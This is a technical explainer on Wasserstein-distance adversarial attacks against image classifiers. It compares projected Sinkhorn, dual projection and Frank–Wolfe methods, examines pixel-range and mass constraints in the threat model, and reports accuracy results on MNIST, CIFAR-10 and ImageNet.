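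Another option is to reduce the number of unknowns. Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, describe an attack that searches over flows between neighbouring pixels, a representation they take from Levine and Feizi. An MNIST digit has 1,512 such flows, compared with 614,656 entries in a full transport plan, and the Wasserstein ball becomes an $\ell_1$ ball of flows. The method requires distances measured along rows and columns, so a diagonal move has length 2 instead of 1.41. Dual projection works with any cost matrix in which staying put has zero cost and every move has a positive cost. Some flows in the $\ell_1$ ball also take more brightness from a pixel than it has, which the row sums of a transport plan rule out.

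### What the method guarantees

Dual projection finds the nearest allowed plan to within a chosen numerical tolerance. It has no entropy term, so small steps no longer shrink towards the original image. If plans are limited to a local window, the projection is exact only among plans that fit that window.

The guarantee for the whole attack is weaker. If the loss were a concave function of the image, PGD with exact projections would find the global maximum. A neural network's loss is not concave, and Wu and colleagues claim only that the attack converges to a stationary point, where no small allowed change raises the loss to first order. (The usual proofs also require a smooth loss and suitable step sizes.)

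Searching over plans does not create additional stationary points at which the attack could get stuck. To first order, changing a plan changes the loss by

$$\sum_{i,j} g_j \, \Delta\Pi_{ij} = \sum_j g_j \, \Delta z_j ,$$

which depends only on the change in the image. If no allowed change to the plan improves the loss to first order, then no allowed change to the image does either. But a stationary point may still have a much lower loss than the best image in the ball.

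## How does the Frank–Wolfe attack avoid projection?

Dual projection is exact, but the attacker has to run it after every gradient step and tune the size of that step. Wu and colleagues therefore used the Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956, to build a second attack. Each step of this attack stays within the allowed set, so it needs no projection.

### Moving towards the best allowed plan

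Each iteration has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient and replace the loss by its linear approximation at the current plan.
2. Find the allowed plan that is best for this linear version.
3. Move part of the way from the current plan towards it.

Let $H$ be the negative of the gradient with respect to the plan, so that $H_{ij} = -g_j$. The second and third parts are then

$$\hat\Pi = \arg\min_{\Pi \ge 0} \ \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} H_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \le \delta ,$$

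$$\Pi^{(t+1)} = (1 - \eta_t)\,\Pi^{(t)} + \eta_t\,\hat\Pi, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{t+1} .$$

A routine that solves the first problem is a linear minimisation oracle.

The new plan is allowed because it is a weighted average of two allowed plans. Both have row sums $x$, so their average does too. Both have a transport cost of at most $\delta$, and the cost is linear in the plan, so the average also stays within $\delta$. No entry can become negative, because $\eta_t$ is never above 1.

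The steps have sizes 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. The first step replaces the starting plan completely, so after $T$ steps the plan is a weighted average of all the oracle's answers, with weight $2t/(T(T+1))$ on answer $t$. After three steps, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

In the row of five equally bright pixels, with gradient $(0.1, -0.1, 1, -1, 0.1)$ and budget 0.1, the best plan for the linear version moves 0.1 from the fourth pixel to the third. The first step therefore reaches the best allowed image, while dual projection took two steps. The attacker also didn't have to choose a step direction, because the oracle already accounts for the shape of the allowed set.

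Searching over plans instead of images also matters less for Frank–Wolfe than for PGD. Jaggi (*Revisiting Frank-Wolfe*, 2013) points out that linear changes of variables don't affect the method. An image is a linear function of its plan, so if the oracle is exact and ties are broken the same way, the attack produces the same images whether it searches over plans or images.

### Earlier attacks on ℓp balls

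Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, had already applied the method to $\ell_p$ balls. *SAIF* (2022), a paper on a later attack that changes only a few pixels, calls theirs the first Frank–Wolfe attack. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the oracle moves every pixel by the full radius in the direction that helps the attack. A single full step is therefore the fast gradient sign method, and later steps average several of these moves.

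The Frank–Wolfe attack was meant to make smaller changes to the image. The survey *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) explains that projection-based attacks tend to reach the boundary of the ball quickly, while Frank–Wolfe attacks tend to stay inside it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 250 ImageNet photographs with a radius of 0.05, requiring each attack to produce a chosen wrong label. Both PGD and their Frank–Wolfe attack always succeeded, but the average distortion was 0.049 for PGD and 0.019 for the Frank–Wolfe attack.

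Avoiding projection saves more time for $\ell_1$ balls than for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ balls, where projection is just as easy as linear minimization. For $\ell_1$ balls, the linear minimization oracle only has to find the largest gradient entry, which Combettes and Pokutta (2021), in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*, found to be about 100 times faster than projection for long vectors.

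In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) compared Frank–Wolfe with PGD under an $\ell_1$ limit. Ten Frank–Wolfe steps lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.4% to 92.1% while changing fewer than three pixel values per image on average. Ten PGD steps changed nearly all 3,072 values and left accuracy at 94.2%. The radius was only about 0.25, far below the common value of 12, so neither attack could change the images much. The dense PGD changes also suggest that PGD used sign steps, in which case part of the difference would come from the step direction, as it did for Hu and colleagues.

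### The oracle for transport plans

For transport plans, the linear problem has no one-line answer, and general linear programming solvers are too slow for large images. Wu and colleagues again replace the budget limit with a price $\psi$ per unit of transport cost. For a fixed price, the rows are independent, and the best use of pixel $i$'s brightness is to send all of it to the position where $H_{ij} + \psi C_{ij}$ is smallest. This gives the dual function

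$$D(\psi) = -\psi\delta + \sum_i x_i \min_j \left( H_{ij} + \psi C_{ij} \right) .$$

Each minimum is over a finite number of straight lines, so $D$ is concave and piecewise linear. The optimal Lagrange multiplier lies between 0 and $2\max|H_{ij}| / \min_{i \ne j} C_{ij}$, because above that limit each minimum is reached by leaving the pixel's brightness in place. Bisection on the slope of $D$ finds it quickly.

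Recovering a plan from the price is difficult. Take the white and black pixels from the previous section, with $x = (1, 0)$, a cost of 1 for moving between them, and $\delta = 0.5$. Let the first row of $H$ be $(1, -1)$, so that moving brightness to the second pixel raises the loss. The second row doesn't matter, because the second pixel has no brightness to send. The best plan moves half of the brightness, which uses the whole budget.

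The dual function $-0.5\psi + \min(1, \psi - 1)$ rises until $\psi = 2$ and falls afterwards, so its maximum is at $\psi = 2$. At that value the first row of $H + \psi C$ is $(1, 1)$, so every way of splitting the brightness minimises the penalised objective. This includes moving nothing, which leaves the budget unused, and moving everything, which uses twice the budget.

The outcome then depends on rounding error. If the computed multiplier is slightly below 2, the rule moves all the mass and the image leaves the Wasserstein ball; if it is slightly above 2, the rule moves none. A more precise search still cannot produce the half-and-half split.

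The problem also occurs in larger images. The budget for the CIFAR-10 photograph considered earlier was about 7.7, and moving one fully white pixel by two positions uses 2 of that. A wrong decision about a single tied pixel can therefore leave about a quarter of the budget unused or exceed the budget by that much. An attacker could use the budget constraint to resolve the ties, but Wu and colleagues note that this generally requires solving a linear system, which is poorly suited to graphics processors.

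### A small entropy term breaks the tie

Their solution is to add entropic regularisation to the linear problem:

$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0} \ \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} H_{ij} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} \log \Pi_{ij} ,$$

with the same row sums and budget. For any price there is now exactly one best plan:

$$\Pi_{ij} = x_i \, \frac{e^{-(H_{ij} + \psi C_{ij})/\gamma}}{\sum_k e^{-(H_{ik} + \psi C_{ik})/\gamma}} .$$

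This is a softmin, a smooth version of choosing the smallest entry. Each pixel sends most of its brightness to the best position and exponentially less to worse ones. Unlike the Sinkhorn iteration, the formula has no column factors, because the columns have no required sums. The attacker can therefore compute each row directly instead of alternating between rows and columns.

In the two-pixel example, the share of brightness that moves is $1/(1 + e^{(\psi - 2)/\gamma})$. At $\psi = 2$ this is exactly one half for any $\gamma$, and small errors in the price no longer cause a jump:

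| Price $\psi$ | Share moved, no entropy | Share moved, $\gamma = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.999 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1.9999 | 1 | 0.525 |
| 2 | any value from 0 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 2.0001 | 0 | 0.475 |
| 2.001 | 0 | 0.269 |

The entropy term also smooths the dual function, which becomes

$$D_\gamma(\psi) = -\psi\delta + \gamma \sum_{i:\,x_i>0} x_i \log x_i - \gamma \sum_i x_i \log \sum_j e^{-(H_{ij} + \psi C_{ij})/\gamma} .$$

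Its slope is the cost of the softmin plan minus $\delta$. The attacker can therefore use the same bisection as in dual projection, with the softmin in place of the row projections. The search starts from the interval

$$0 \le \psi^\star \le \frac{\max\left(0,\ 2\max_{i,j}|H_{ij}| + \gamma \log\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{i,j} x_i C_{ij}\right)\right)}{\min_{i \ne j} C_{ij}} .$$

The logarithm accounts for the small amounts of brightness that the softmin sends to every position. In the example, with $\gamma = 0.001$, the upper limit is 2.0007, and 15 halvings narrow the interval to about 0.00006. As before, the attacker builds the final plan from the upper end.

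Wu and colleagues tried Newton's method, which might have been faster now that the dual function has a second derivative, but found that it sometimes failed to converge. When $\gamma$ is small, the function is still almost piecewise linear, so a Newton step can easily overshoot.

Instead of using entropy, the attacker could keep the original linear problem and mix the plans from the two ends of the final interval. One plan has a transport cost above $\delta$ and the other is within the limit, so they can be mixed to give a cost of exactly $\delta$. In the example, equal parts of "move everything" and "move nothing" give the right answer. The loss from mixing is at most the width of the interval times the amount by which the first plan's cost exceeds $\delta$.

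Dual projection could also serve as the oracle. Woodstock (2025) proves in *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection* that projecting the point $-\lambda H$ solves the linear problem to any desired precision if $\lambda$ is large enough. For a set with flat faces, such as the set of allowed plans, a finite $\lambda$ gives an exact answer. But projecting would bring back the sorting that the softmin avoids, and Woodstock does not recommend using it in practice.

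### Why entropy does less harm here

The entropy term weakened projected Sinkhorn because it was weighed against a squared distance that could become tiny. In the oracle, it is weighed against the gradient instead. Wu and colleagues divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry at every iteration, so the largest entry of $H$ always has absolute value 1, however close the current image is to the original.

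This normalisation is essential with the entropy term, though it would not change the oracle's answer without it. If the gradient were left unnormalised with a largest entry of $10^{-6}$, and $\gamma$ were $10^{-3}$, the softmin would send almost equal amounts to all positions at the same distance, whatever their effect on the loss. The brightness $x_i$ only multiplies the whole row, so the image's total mass does not change the balance between the gradient and the entropy term. Wu and colleagues could use the same $\gamma = 10^{-3}$ on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

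*An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (Weed, 2018) shows that adding entropy to a linear program worsens the objective by at most $\gamma$ times the range of possible entropies. With 5-by-5 windows and $\gamma = 10^{-3}$, this bound is about 0.0032 per unit of image mass. A plan can gain at most $2\epsilon$ per unit of mass, because normalised gradient entries differ by at most 2 and every move has a transport cost of at least 1. At a radius of 0.1 the possible gain is 0.2, so the error is negligible. At a radius of 0.005 the possible gain is only 0.01, and the bound allows an error of about a third of that.

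The actual error is probably far smaller. Weed also proves that it shrinks exponentially once $\gamma$ is small compared with the gap between the best solution and the next-best corner of the allowed set. That gap can be tiny for a whole photograph, but once the multiplier $\psi$ is fixed, each row is a separate problem. With 25 possible positions per row, the exponential decay begins when the best position is ahead by about $4.2\gamma$, or 0.0042. Where the gradient is uniform, a pixel sends each adjacent neighbour $e^{-\psi/\gamma}$ times the brightness it keeps, and this factor is below 0.00005 once $\psi$ exceeds $10\gamma$.

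A large $\gamma$ is still harmful. At $\gamma = 10$, the value that reproduced the outlines of objects, the gradient can change the ratio of the amounts sent to two equally distant positions by a factor of at most $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, so the plan mostly blurs the image.

Reducing $\gamma$ has little downside, however. The bisection halves its interval every round regardless of $\gamma$, whereas projected Sinkhorn slows down as $\gamma$ falls. Overflow is also easy to prevent by subtracting the smallest entry of each row of $H + \psi C$ before taking exponentials, which leaves the softmin unchanged and keeps every exponential at or below 1.

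The attack can also make progress despite small errors in the oracle. For a concave loss, Jaggi proves that the gap between the loss and its maximum shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, provided the oracle's error shrinks at the same rate. A fixed $\gamma$ does not satisfy that condition, but a similar argument shows that the final gap is no larger than the oracle's error. For a neural network, Frank–Wolfe has no stronger guarantee than PGD.

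### Less tuning for a little less strength

Each round of the search takes on the order of $n^2$ operations with a full plan and $nk^2$ with a local one. Dual projection has an extra logarithmic factor because it requires sorting, which the softmin does not. The attack also needs little tuning. Wu and colleagues used the same step schedule on all three datasets, while for dual projection they tried four step sizes and chose 0.1 for MNIST and 0.01 for the other two.

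The Frank–Wolfe attack is usually slightly weaker than dual projection. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the oracle is approximate and they did not tune the step schedule. Averaging the oracle's answers probably also weakens the attack. If one answer moves 0.1 of brightness to the right and another moves 0.1 back, their equal average still uses 0.1 of the budget but leaves the image unchanged. Chen and colleagues valued the method for staying inside the ball, but at a fixed radius this leaves budget unused. In the MNIST test of unused budget at radius 0.5, the Frank–Wolfe images were on average 0.428 from the originals before the pixel-range correction, compared with 0.493 for dual projection.

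## Which attacked images are valid?

On MNIST, the stronger attacks produce images with pixels up to four times brighter than white, which ordinary image formats cannot store. The 2019 threat model also wrongly allowed some images because it ignored total brightness. Using images like these makes a classifier look weaker than it is, while a poor optimiser makes it look stronger.

### Dimming an image at no cost

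Wong and colleagues defined their threat model for images scaled to a mass of 1. Hu and colleagues point out that this scaling erases the difference between an image and a dimmer copy. If an attacker divides every pixel by 30, the scaled image stays the same, so the Wasserstein distance between the original and the dimmer copy is 0.

They tried this on the MNIST test set, against a model that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. The model misclassified 86% of the dimmed digits, although the attack used no gradients or search.

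Digits that fool the model after being dimmed by a factor of 30 are stronger evidence against the definition than against the model, because they are nearly black. A white pixel dimmed that much has a value of about 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. But Hu and colleagues also show a digit that fooled the model at a third of its original brightness, which should still be easy to read.

Their repaired definition adds two conditions to the limit on distance:

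$$\mathcal{B}(x, \epsilon) = \Big\{ z : \ W(x, z) \le \epsilon, \quad \sum_i z_i = \sum_i x_i, \quad 0 \le z_i \le 1 \Big\} .$$

Here $W$ is still the distance between the scaled images, but the attacked image must now have the same total mass as the original, and every pixel must lie in the valid range.

The published results of the 2019 attack did not depend on the dimming loophole, because the attack restores the original image's total mass after every projection, and only clipping can then change it. The loophole matters for claims of robustness, because under the old definition a model that misclassifies dimmed digits is not robust at any radius.

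The repaired definition, read literally, still has a gap for colour images. Hu and colleagues scale each colour channel separately and add up the three distances, but they fix only the total mass of the whole image. An attacker could therefore dim the red channel and brighten the blue one by the same amount, and the distance would still be 0. Their algorithm cannot do this because it moves mass only within channels. Requiring each channel to keep its own mass would close the gap in the definition.

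None of these conditions guarantees that an attacked image still shows the same thing. Wu notes that a large budget can change an image's meaning under any threat model, and that this seems to have happened in some of his own illustrations. One remedy he mentions is to exclude changes that would also alter an ideal classifier's answer, but nobody has such a classifier.

### Should total brightness stay fixed?

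The equal-mass rule replaces one extreme with another: dimming used to cost nothing, and now no budget allows it.

Subramanyam, in *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, uses unbalanced transport instead. The plan's row and column sums no longer have to match the two images exactly, but any mismatch adds a penalty with weight $\tau$. Leaving out the entropy term, the penalty for dimming an image to a fraction $c$ of its brightness works out at

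$$\tau \left(1 - \sqrt{c}\right)^2$$

per unit of original mass. With Subramanyam's setting of $\tau = 0.01$, dimming by a factor of 30 costs about 0.0067, less than moving 1% of the mass by one pixel. Even this small amount does not count towards the attack's limit of 0.2, which applies only to transport cost.

Subramanyam reports that the attack took 3.2 minutes on the MNIST test set, compared with 43 minutes for Hu and colleagues' attack, and reduced a standard model's accuracy to 1.7%. But, as Subramanyam acknowledges, unbalanced distances are not comparable with the earlier ones, so the low accuracy does not show that the attack is stronger at the same budget. *Quantifying the noise sensitivity of the Wasserstein metric for images* (2025) also notes that unbalanced distances usually come with extra parameters to choose. In this attack, the choice of $\tau$ determines how severe the dimming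 is.

### Clipping removes brightness

Attacks on $\ell_p$ balls usually keep pixels in the valid range by clipping. The original pixel values already lie between 0 and 1, so clipping never moves a changed pixel further from its original value and never increases the $\ell_p$ distance. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that projecting and then clipping gives the exact nearest valid image for $\ell_\infty$ balls. For $\ell_2$ balls, the result is valid but generally not the nearest.

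In a Wasserstein attack, clipping destroys mass. Take the row $(1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5)$, which has a mass of 2, and a radius of 0.1, which gives a budget of 0.2. Suppose the attack spends the whole budget on moving 0.2 from the second pixel to the first, which is already white:

| | Pixel values | Total mass | Distance per unit of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | 2 | 0 |
| Attacked | (1.2, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.5) | 2 | 0.1 |
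| Clipped | (1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.5) | 1.8 | 0.139, after scaling |
| Nearest valid image | (1, 0.38, 0.06, 0.04, 0.52) | 2 | 0.1 |

The clipped row has lost 0.2 of its mass, so no transport plan connects it to the original. Wu and colleagues call the distance undefined here. If we scale both rows to a mass of 1, as Hu and colleagues do, the distance is 0.139, which is 39% over the limit. Scaling makes up for the lost mass by brightening every remaining pixel. The fifth pixel's share rises from 25% to 27.8%, and that brightness would have to come from the second pixel, three positions away.

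The last row of the table shows the valid image closest to the attacked one. The white pixel cannot get any brighter, so the second pixel's brightness moves to the right instead.

The 2019 attack left so much of its budget unused that clipping rarely pushed its images outside the ball. When Hu and colleagues combined a stronger attack with the original projection and clipping, the images exceeded the budget by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%. An image reported at radius 0.1 could therefore be more than 0.3 from the original.

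The lower end of the pixel range needs no such care, because a plan's row sums already stop a pixel from sending more mass than it has. Methods that search over flows between neighbouring pixels do not have this limit built in. Wegel and colleagues found that excluding impossible flows also improves robustness guarantees, and in one example it made the guaranteed radius about 1.6 times larger.

### A pixel limit inside the Sinkhorn iteration

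To avoid clipping, Hu and colleagues add the pixel limit to the projection and call the result constrained Sinkhorn. When an image is scaled to a mass of 1, a white pixel has the value $r = 1/\sum_i x_i$, so the new constraint is $z_j \le r$. For a digit with a mass of 100 before scaling, $r$ is 0.01. Their enlarged gradient step can change a pixel by 0.06, six times the value of white, so it can push pixels well past this limit.

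Each pixel gets its own multiplier $\phi_j \ge 0$, a price on exceeding the limit, and the formula that recovers the image becomes

$$z_j = w_j - \gamma (\beta_j + \phi_j) .$$

The row and budget updates stay the same as in projected Sinkhorn. For the columns, the algorithm first supposes that pixel $j$ is exactly at its limit. Its column then has a known target, as in the ordinary Sinkhorn iteration, and the update needs no Lambert function:

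$$\beta_j \leftarrow \log r - \log s_j, \qquad \phi_j \leftarrow \frac{w_j - r}{\gamma} - \beta_j ,$$

where $s_j$ is again the column sum before the column factor applies. If $\phi_j$ comes out negative, the pixel would stay below the limit anyway. The algorithm then sets $\phi_j$ to zero and uses the 2019 update for that column.

Hu and colleagues also changed the stopping rule, which in 2019 depended only on the dual objective. Constrained Sinkhorn runs until the transport cost exceeds the limit by at most 1% of $\epsilon$ and the scaled image's mass is within 0.01 of 1. For a digit with a mass of 100, the mass can still be off by up to the brightness of one white pixel. Hu and colleagues suggest looser thresholds for adversarial training, where speed matters more than strict validity.

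The extra constraint slows convergence. An attack on the full MNIST test set took 34 minutes with the original projection and 78 minutes with the constrained one. A warm start, which begins each projection from the previous one's final multipliers, cut this to 38 minutes. Using the stronger gradient step as well left the time unchanged.

Constrained Sinkhorn makes the images valid to within these tolerances, but it keeps the entropy term, which still wastes part of the budget.

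### A correction at the end

Wu and colleagues leave the pixel range out of their attacks and correct the final transport plan. If $G$ is the plan that the attack ends with, their capacity-constrained projection solves

$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0} \ \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} (\Pi_{ij} - G_{ij})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} \le 1, \quad \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \le \delta .$$

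Dual projection solves this problem with the added constraint that no column may sum to more than 1, so no pixel can exceed the maximum brightness.

The new constraint gets a price $\mu_j \ge 0$ for each pixel $j$. For fixed prices, the attacker subtracts $\psi C_{ij} + \mu_j$ from every entry of $G$ and projects each row separately, as before. But bisection can find only one unknown at a time, and there are now $n$ pixel prices as well as the price on transport. The algorithm therefore alternates:

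1. Keep the pixel prices fixed and find $\psi$ by bisection.
2. Keep $\psi$ fixed and take 10 or 20 steps of gradient ascent on the pixel prices. The slope for $\mu_j$ is the brightness of pixel $j$ minus 1, so the price rises for overfull pixels and falls for the others, but never below zero. Nesterov acceleration speeds this up by carrying some momentum over from earlier steps.

It takes a few hundred of these alternations to satisfy the pixel limit to about three decimal places. That requires thousands of passes over the plan's rows, while an ordinary dual projection needs about 15, so Wu and colleagues recommend running the correction only once.

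They checked the result on the same 100 MNIST images that they used to measure unspent budget, again at a radius of 0.5. The table gives the highest values found in any of the images:

| Attack | Brightest pixel, before | After | Share of mass above white, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | 1.47 | – | 3.6% | – |
| Dual projection | 4.12 | 1.00 | 15.8% | below 0.0001% |
| Frank–Wolfe | 3.96 | 1.00 | 10.4% | below 0.0001% |

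Even the weak 2019 projection produced pixel values well above white. Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to correct its images, so they left them uncorrected in their comparisons, which gave the projection an advantage over their own corrected attacks.

The correction raised measured accuracy much more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.1, a standard MNIST model had 42.6% accuracy under dual projection before the correction and 63.4% after it. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.001, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3%. Wu and colleagues explain that MNIST digits contain many white pixels, which cannot get any brighter.

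Only the corrected figure was measured on valid images, so the model's true worst-case accuracy on MNIST at this radius is at most 63.4%, and it could be much lower. Some of the uncorrected attacks may have succeeded only because of impossibly bright pixels, but the correction may also have made some attacks fail that a better search could have made valid.

### Why a late correction can weaken the attack

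An attack that ignores the pixel range uses its budget on moves that the correction later undoes. For example, suppose an image has five pixels of brightness 0.8, the budget is 0.4, and the gradient is $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0.9)$. Without a pixel limit, the best plan moves 0.2 into the third pixel from each of its two neighbours. This gives $(0.8, 0.6, 1.2, 0.6, 0.8)$ and raises the loss by about 0.4.

The nearest valid image is $(0.85, 0.65, 1, 0.65, 0.85)$, which raises the loss by only 0.245. An attack that enforced the limit from the start would fill the third pixel and then use the remaining budget on the fifth. It would reach $(0.8, 0.6, 1, 0.6, 1)$, raising the loss by 0.38.

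The correction misses this image because it searches only for a nearby one and ignores the gradient. Wu and colleagues' version also ignores the gradient, but it searches for the nearest plan instead of the nearest image, so its output would differ slightly. If the attack continued after the correction, later steps could recover the lost gain, but this is impossible when the correction comes at the end of the attack.

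Wu and colleagues' own results show a clear sign of this problem. On one adversarially trained MNIST model, accuracy under the corrected Frank–Wolfe attack rose as the radius grew. Every larger ball contains the smaller ones, so a good attack could not have produced this pattern. Without the correction, accuracy fell steadily, as it should.

Croce and Hein made a more direct comparison using $\ell_1$ attacks. In several attacks that projected onto the $\ell_1$ ball and then clipped, they replaced these two steps with an exact projection onto the valid part of the ball. This increased the classifier's loss and lowered its accuracy in almost all cases. They also proved that projecting and then clipping never leaves the image farther from the original than the exact projection does, and often leaves it closer, so the attack cannot reach some of the allowed images.

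A two-pixel example shows how this happens. Let the original be $(0.9, 0.5)$, the $\ell_1$ radius 0.4, and the image after a gradient step $(1.5, 0.8)$. Projecting onto the ball gives $(1.25, 0.55)$, and clipping then gives $(1, 0.55)$, which uses only 0.15 of the allowed 0.4. The exact projection onto the valid images within the ball is $(1, 0.8)$, which uses all of it.

Limiting pixels to a valid range also changes the best direction for a step. In an $\ell_1$ ball without this limit, the best step for a linear loss changes a single pixel, but with the limit it has to spread the change over more pixels. For random images, Croce and Hein calculate that the best step changes more than $2\epsilon$ pixels on average, which is over 24 at the common radius of 12.

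For $\ell_1$ attacks, enforcing every limit at every step takes little extra time. Once the penalty on the total change is fixed, each pixel can be solved separately, so only that one penalty has to be found. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* uses this to enforce the ball, the pixel range and a cap on each pixel's change in a single projection inside the attack loop. A transport plan is harder to split by pixel, because each pixel's brightness depends on how much is moved to it from all its neighbours. A warm start like Hu and colleagues' might still make the capacity-constrained projection fast enough to use throughout an attack, since the penalties for individual pixels should change little from one step to the next.

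## How much stronger are the later attacks?

Wu and colleagues' attacks are far stronger than the 2019 attack, even with a correction that keeps every pixel in the valid range. At a radius of 0.005, dual projection cut a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 3.4%, while the best working version of projected Sinkhorn cut it only to 65.6%. Wong and colleagues had reported 3% for the same network, but at a radius twenty times as large.

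### Undefended models

Wu and colleagues attacked the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers from the 2019 experiments, and a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on 100 ImageNet photographs. Every attack used a fixed radius, straight-line distances and 5-by-5 windows. For projected Sinkhorn, the table gives the lowest accuracy among all the values of $\gamma$ they tried. Its images skipped the pixel-range correction, which works in its favour. All figures are percentages:

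| Dataset and radius | Unaltered images | Projected Sinkhorn | Dual projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9 | 58.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 94.8 | 89.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 94.8 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 72.0 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The gap in accuracy varies with the radius, so we can also compare the radius each attack needs to reduce accuracy by the same amount. On MNIST, projected Sinkhorn needs a radius of nearly 0.3 to match dual projection at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, dual projection reduces accuracy more at 0.001 than projected Sinkhorn does at 0.005. Part of this advantage comes from the better gradient step, as explained earlier. Frank–Wolfe is never more than about 4 percentage points behind dual projection.

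The ImageNet results are less precise, because each of the 100 photographs counts for a full percentage point. The projected Sinkhorn runs probably covered a different number of photographs, since no count out of 100 gives 38.1%.

A fivefold larger radius hardly helped the new attacks on ImageNet. Without the pixel-range correction, dual projection fooled the network on every photograph even at a radius of 0.001, so the network's last few correct answers depend on that correction. A search that kept pixels within the valid range throughout might well eliminate most of those correct answers.

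The same radius also allows much more movement in a larger image. If pixel values average 0.5, a radius of 0.001 lets the attacker move about 75 units of brightness by one pixel in an ImageNet image, but only 1.5 units in one from CIFAR-10.

### Running time

Wu and colleagues timed a single round of each method on a P100 graphics processor. Dual projection was five to seven times faster per round than projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about twice as fast on ImageNet. The search inside the Frank–Wolfe attack was two to three times faster than dual projection.

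The new methods also need fewer rounds. Both usually stop after 15, while the strongest working versions of projected Sinkhorn needed about 110 on MNIST, 79 on CIFAR-10 and 72 on ImageNet. By these figures, one dual projection is roughly 25 to 50 times faster than one projected Sinkhorn on the two small datasets, and about 10 times faster on ImageNet.

The timings depend on the hardware. On another GPU, an RTX 2080 Ti, a round of projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster than a round of dual projection on ImageNet, but it took at least twice as long as a round of the Frank–Wolfe search. Dual projection would still finish before projected Sinkhorn because it needs about a fifth as many rounds.

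None of these figures includes the much slower pixel-range correction at the end, which could take longer than a short attack itself.

The total time also depends on the number of gradient steps. Frank–Wolfe with its default schedule lowered accuracy very quickly in the first iterations. Dual projection was sometimes slightly quicker, but only with a carefully tuned step size.

### Models trained against the first attack

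Wong and colleagues had also trained classifiers on images from their own attack, and these models seemed to resist it well. Wu and colleagues tested the released versions. The MNIST model classifies 97.3% of unaltered digits correctly, and its training used radii from 0.1 to 2.1. The table gives its accuracy at five radii:

| Attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, $\gamma = 1/1000$ | 95.0 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
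| Projected Sinkhorn, $\gamma = 1/1500$ | 93.8 | 90.0 | 82.7 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| Dual projection | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 4.8 | 21.6 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 39.6 |
| Frank–Wolfe, uncorrected | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

At the smallest radius, the adversarially trained model's accuracy is 95.0% under projected Sinkhorn, the attack used in training, but 1.1% under dual projection. The undefended model's accuracy under dual projection is 63.4%, so training made the classifier much easier to fool with that attack. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to projected Sinkhorn. It may have become more robust to the blurry changes that this attack makes but more sensitive to sparse ones.

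Hu and colleagues' results also give no sign that training helped. Their attack fooled the trained MNIST model on half of the digits at a radius of about 0.1, whereas fooling a standard model took a radius of 0.135 on average. The comparison is slightly inexact because the first figure is a median and the second is an average.

On CIFAR-10, the trained model kept some of its robustness under the later attacks. It classified 81.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. At a radius of 0.005, its accuracy was 81.5% under projected Sinkhorn with the original $\gamma$, 42.2% under dual projection and 41.2% under Frank–Wolfe. The last two figures are about half the first, but far above the undefended model's 3.4%.

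It is unclear why training helped on one dataset and hurt on the other. One possible reason is that the CIFAR-10 test was easier relative to the training. The largest training radius was 0.38, 76 times the largest test radius, so even a very wasteful attack could have covered the small changes in the test. On MNIST, it was only about four times the largest test radius. But the MNIST model had already failed at 0.1, so this can't be the whole explanation.

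### Why one attack is not enough

The pixel-range correction can weaken the Frank–Wolfe attack as the radius grows. In the table, accuracy rises from 4.8% to 39.6%.

A row of four pixels shows how a larger budget can backfire. Let every pixel have brightness 0.8 and let the gradient be $(1, -0.5, -1, -1)$. The most efficient move is from the second pixel to the first:

| Budget | Attacked image | Nearest valid image | Gain in loss after correction |
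|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8) | the same | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | (1.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8) | (1, 0.467, 0.867, 0.867) | 0.23 |

With the smaller budget, the first pixel just reaches white and the image needs no correction. With the larger one, the first pixel overflows, and the correction spreads the excess over the other three. Two of them are pixels that the attacker would have liked to darken. (As before, the example uses the nearest image instead of the nearest plan.)

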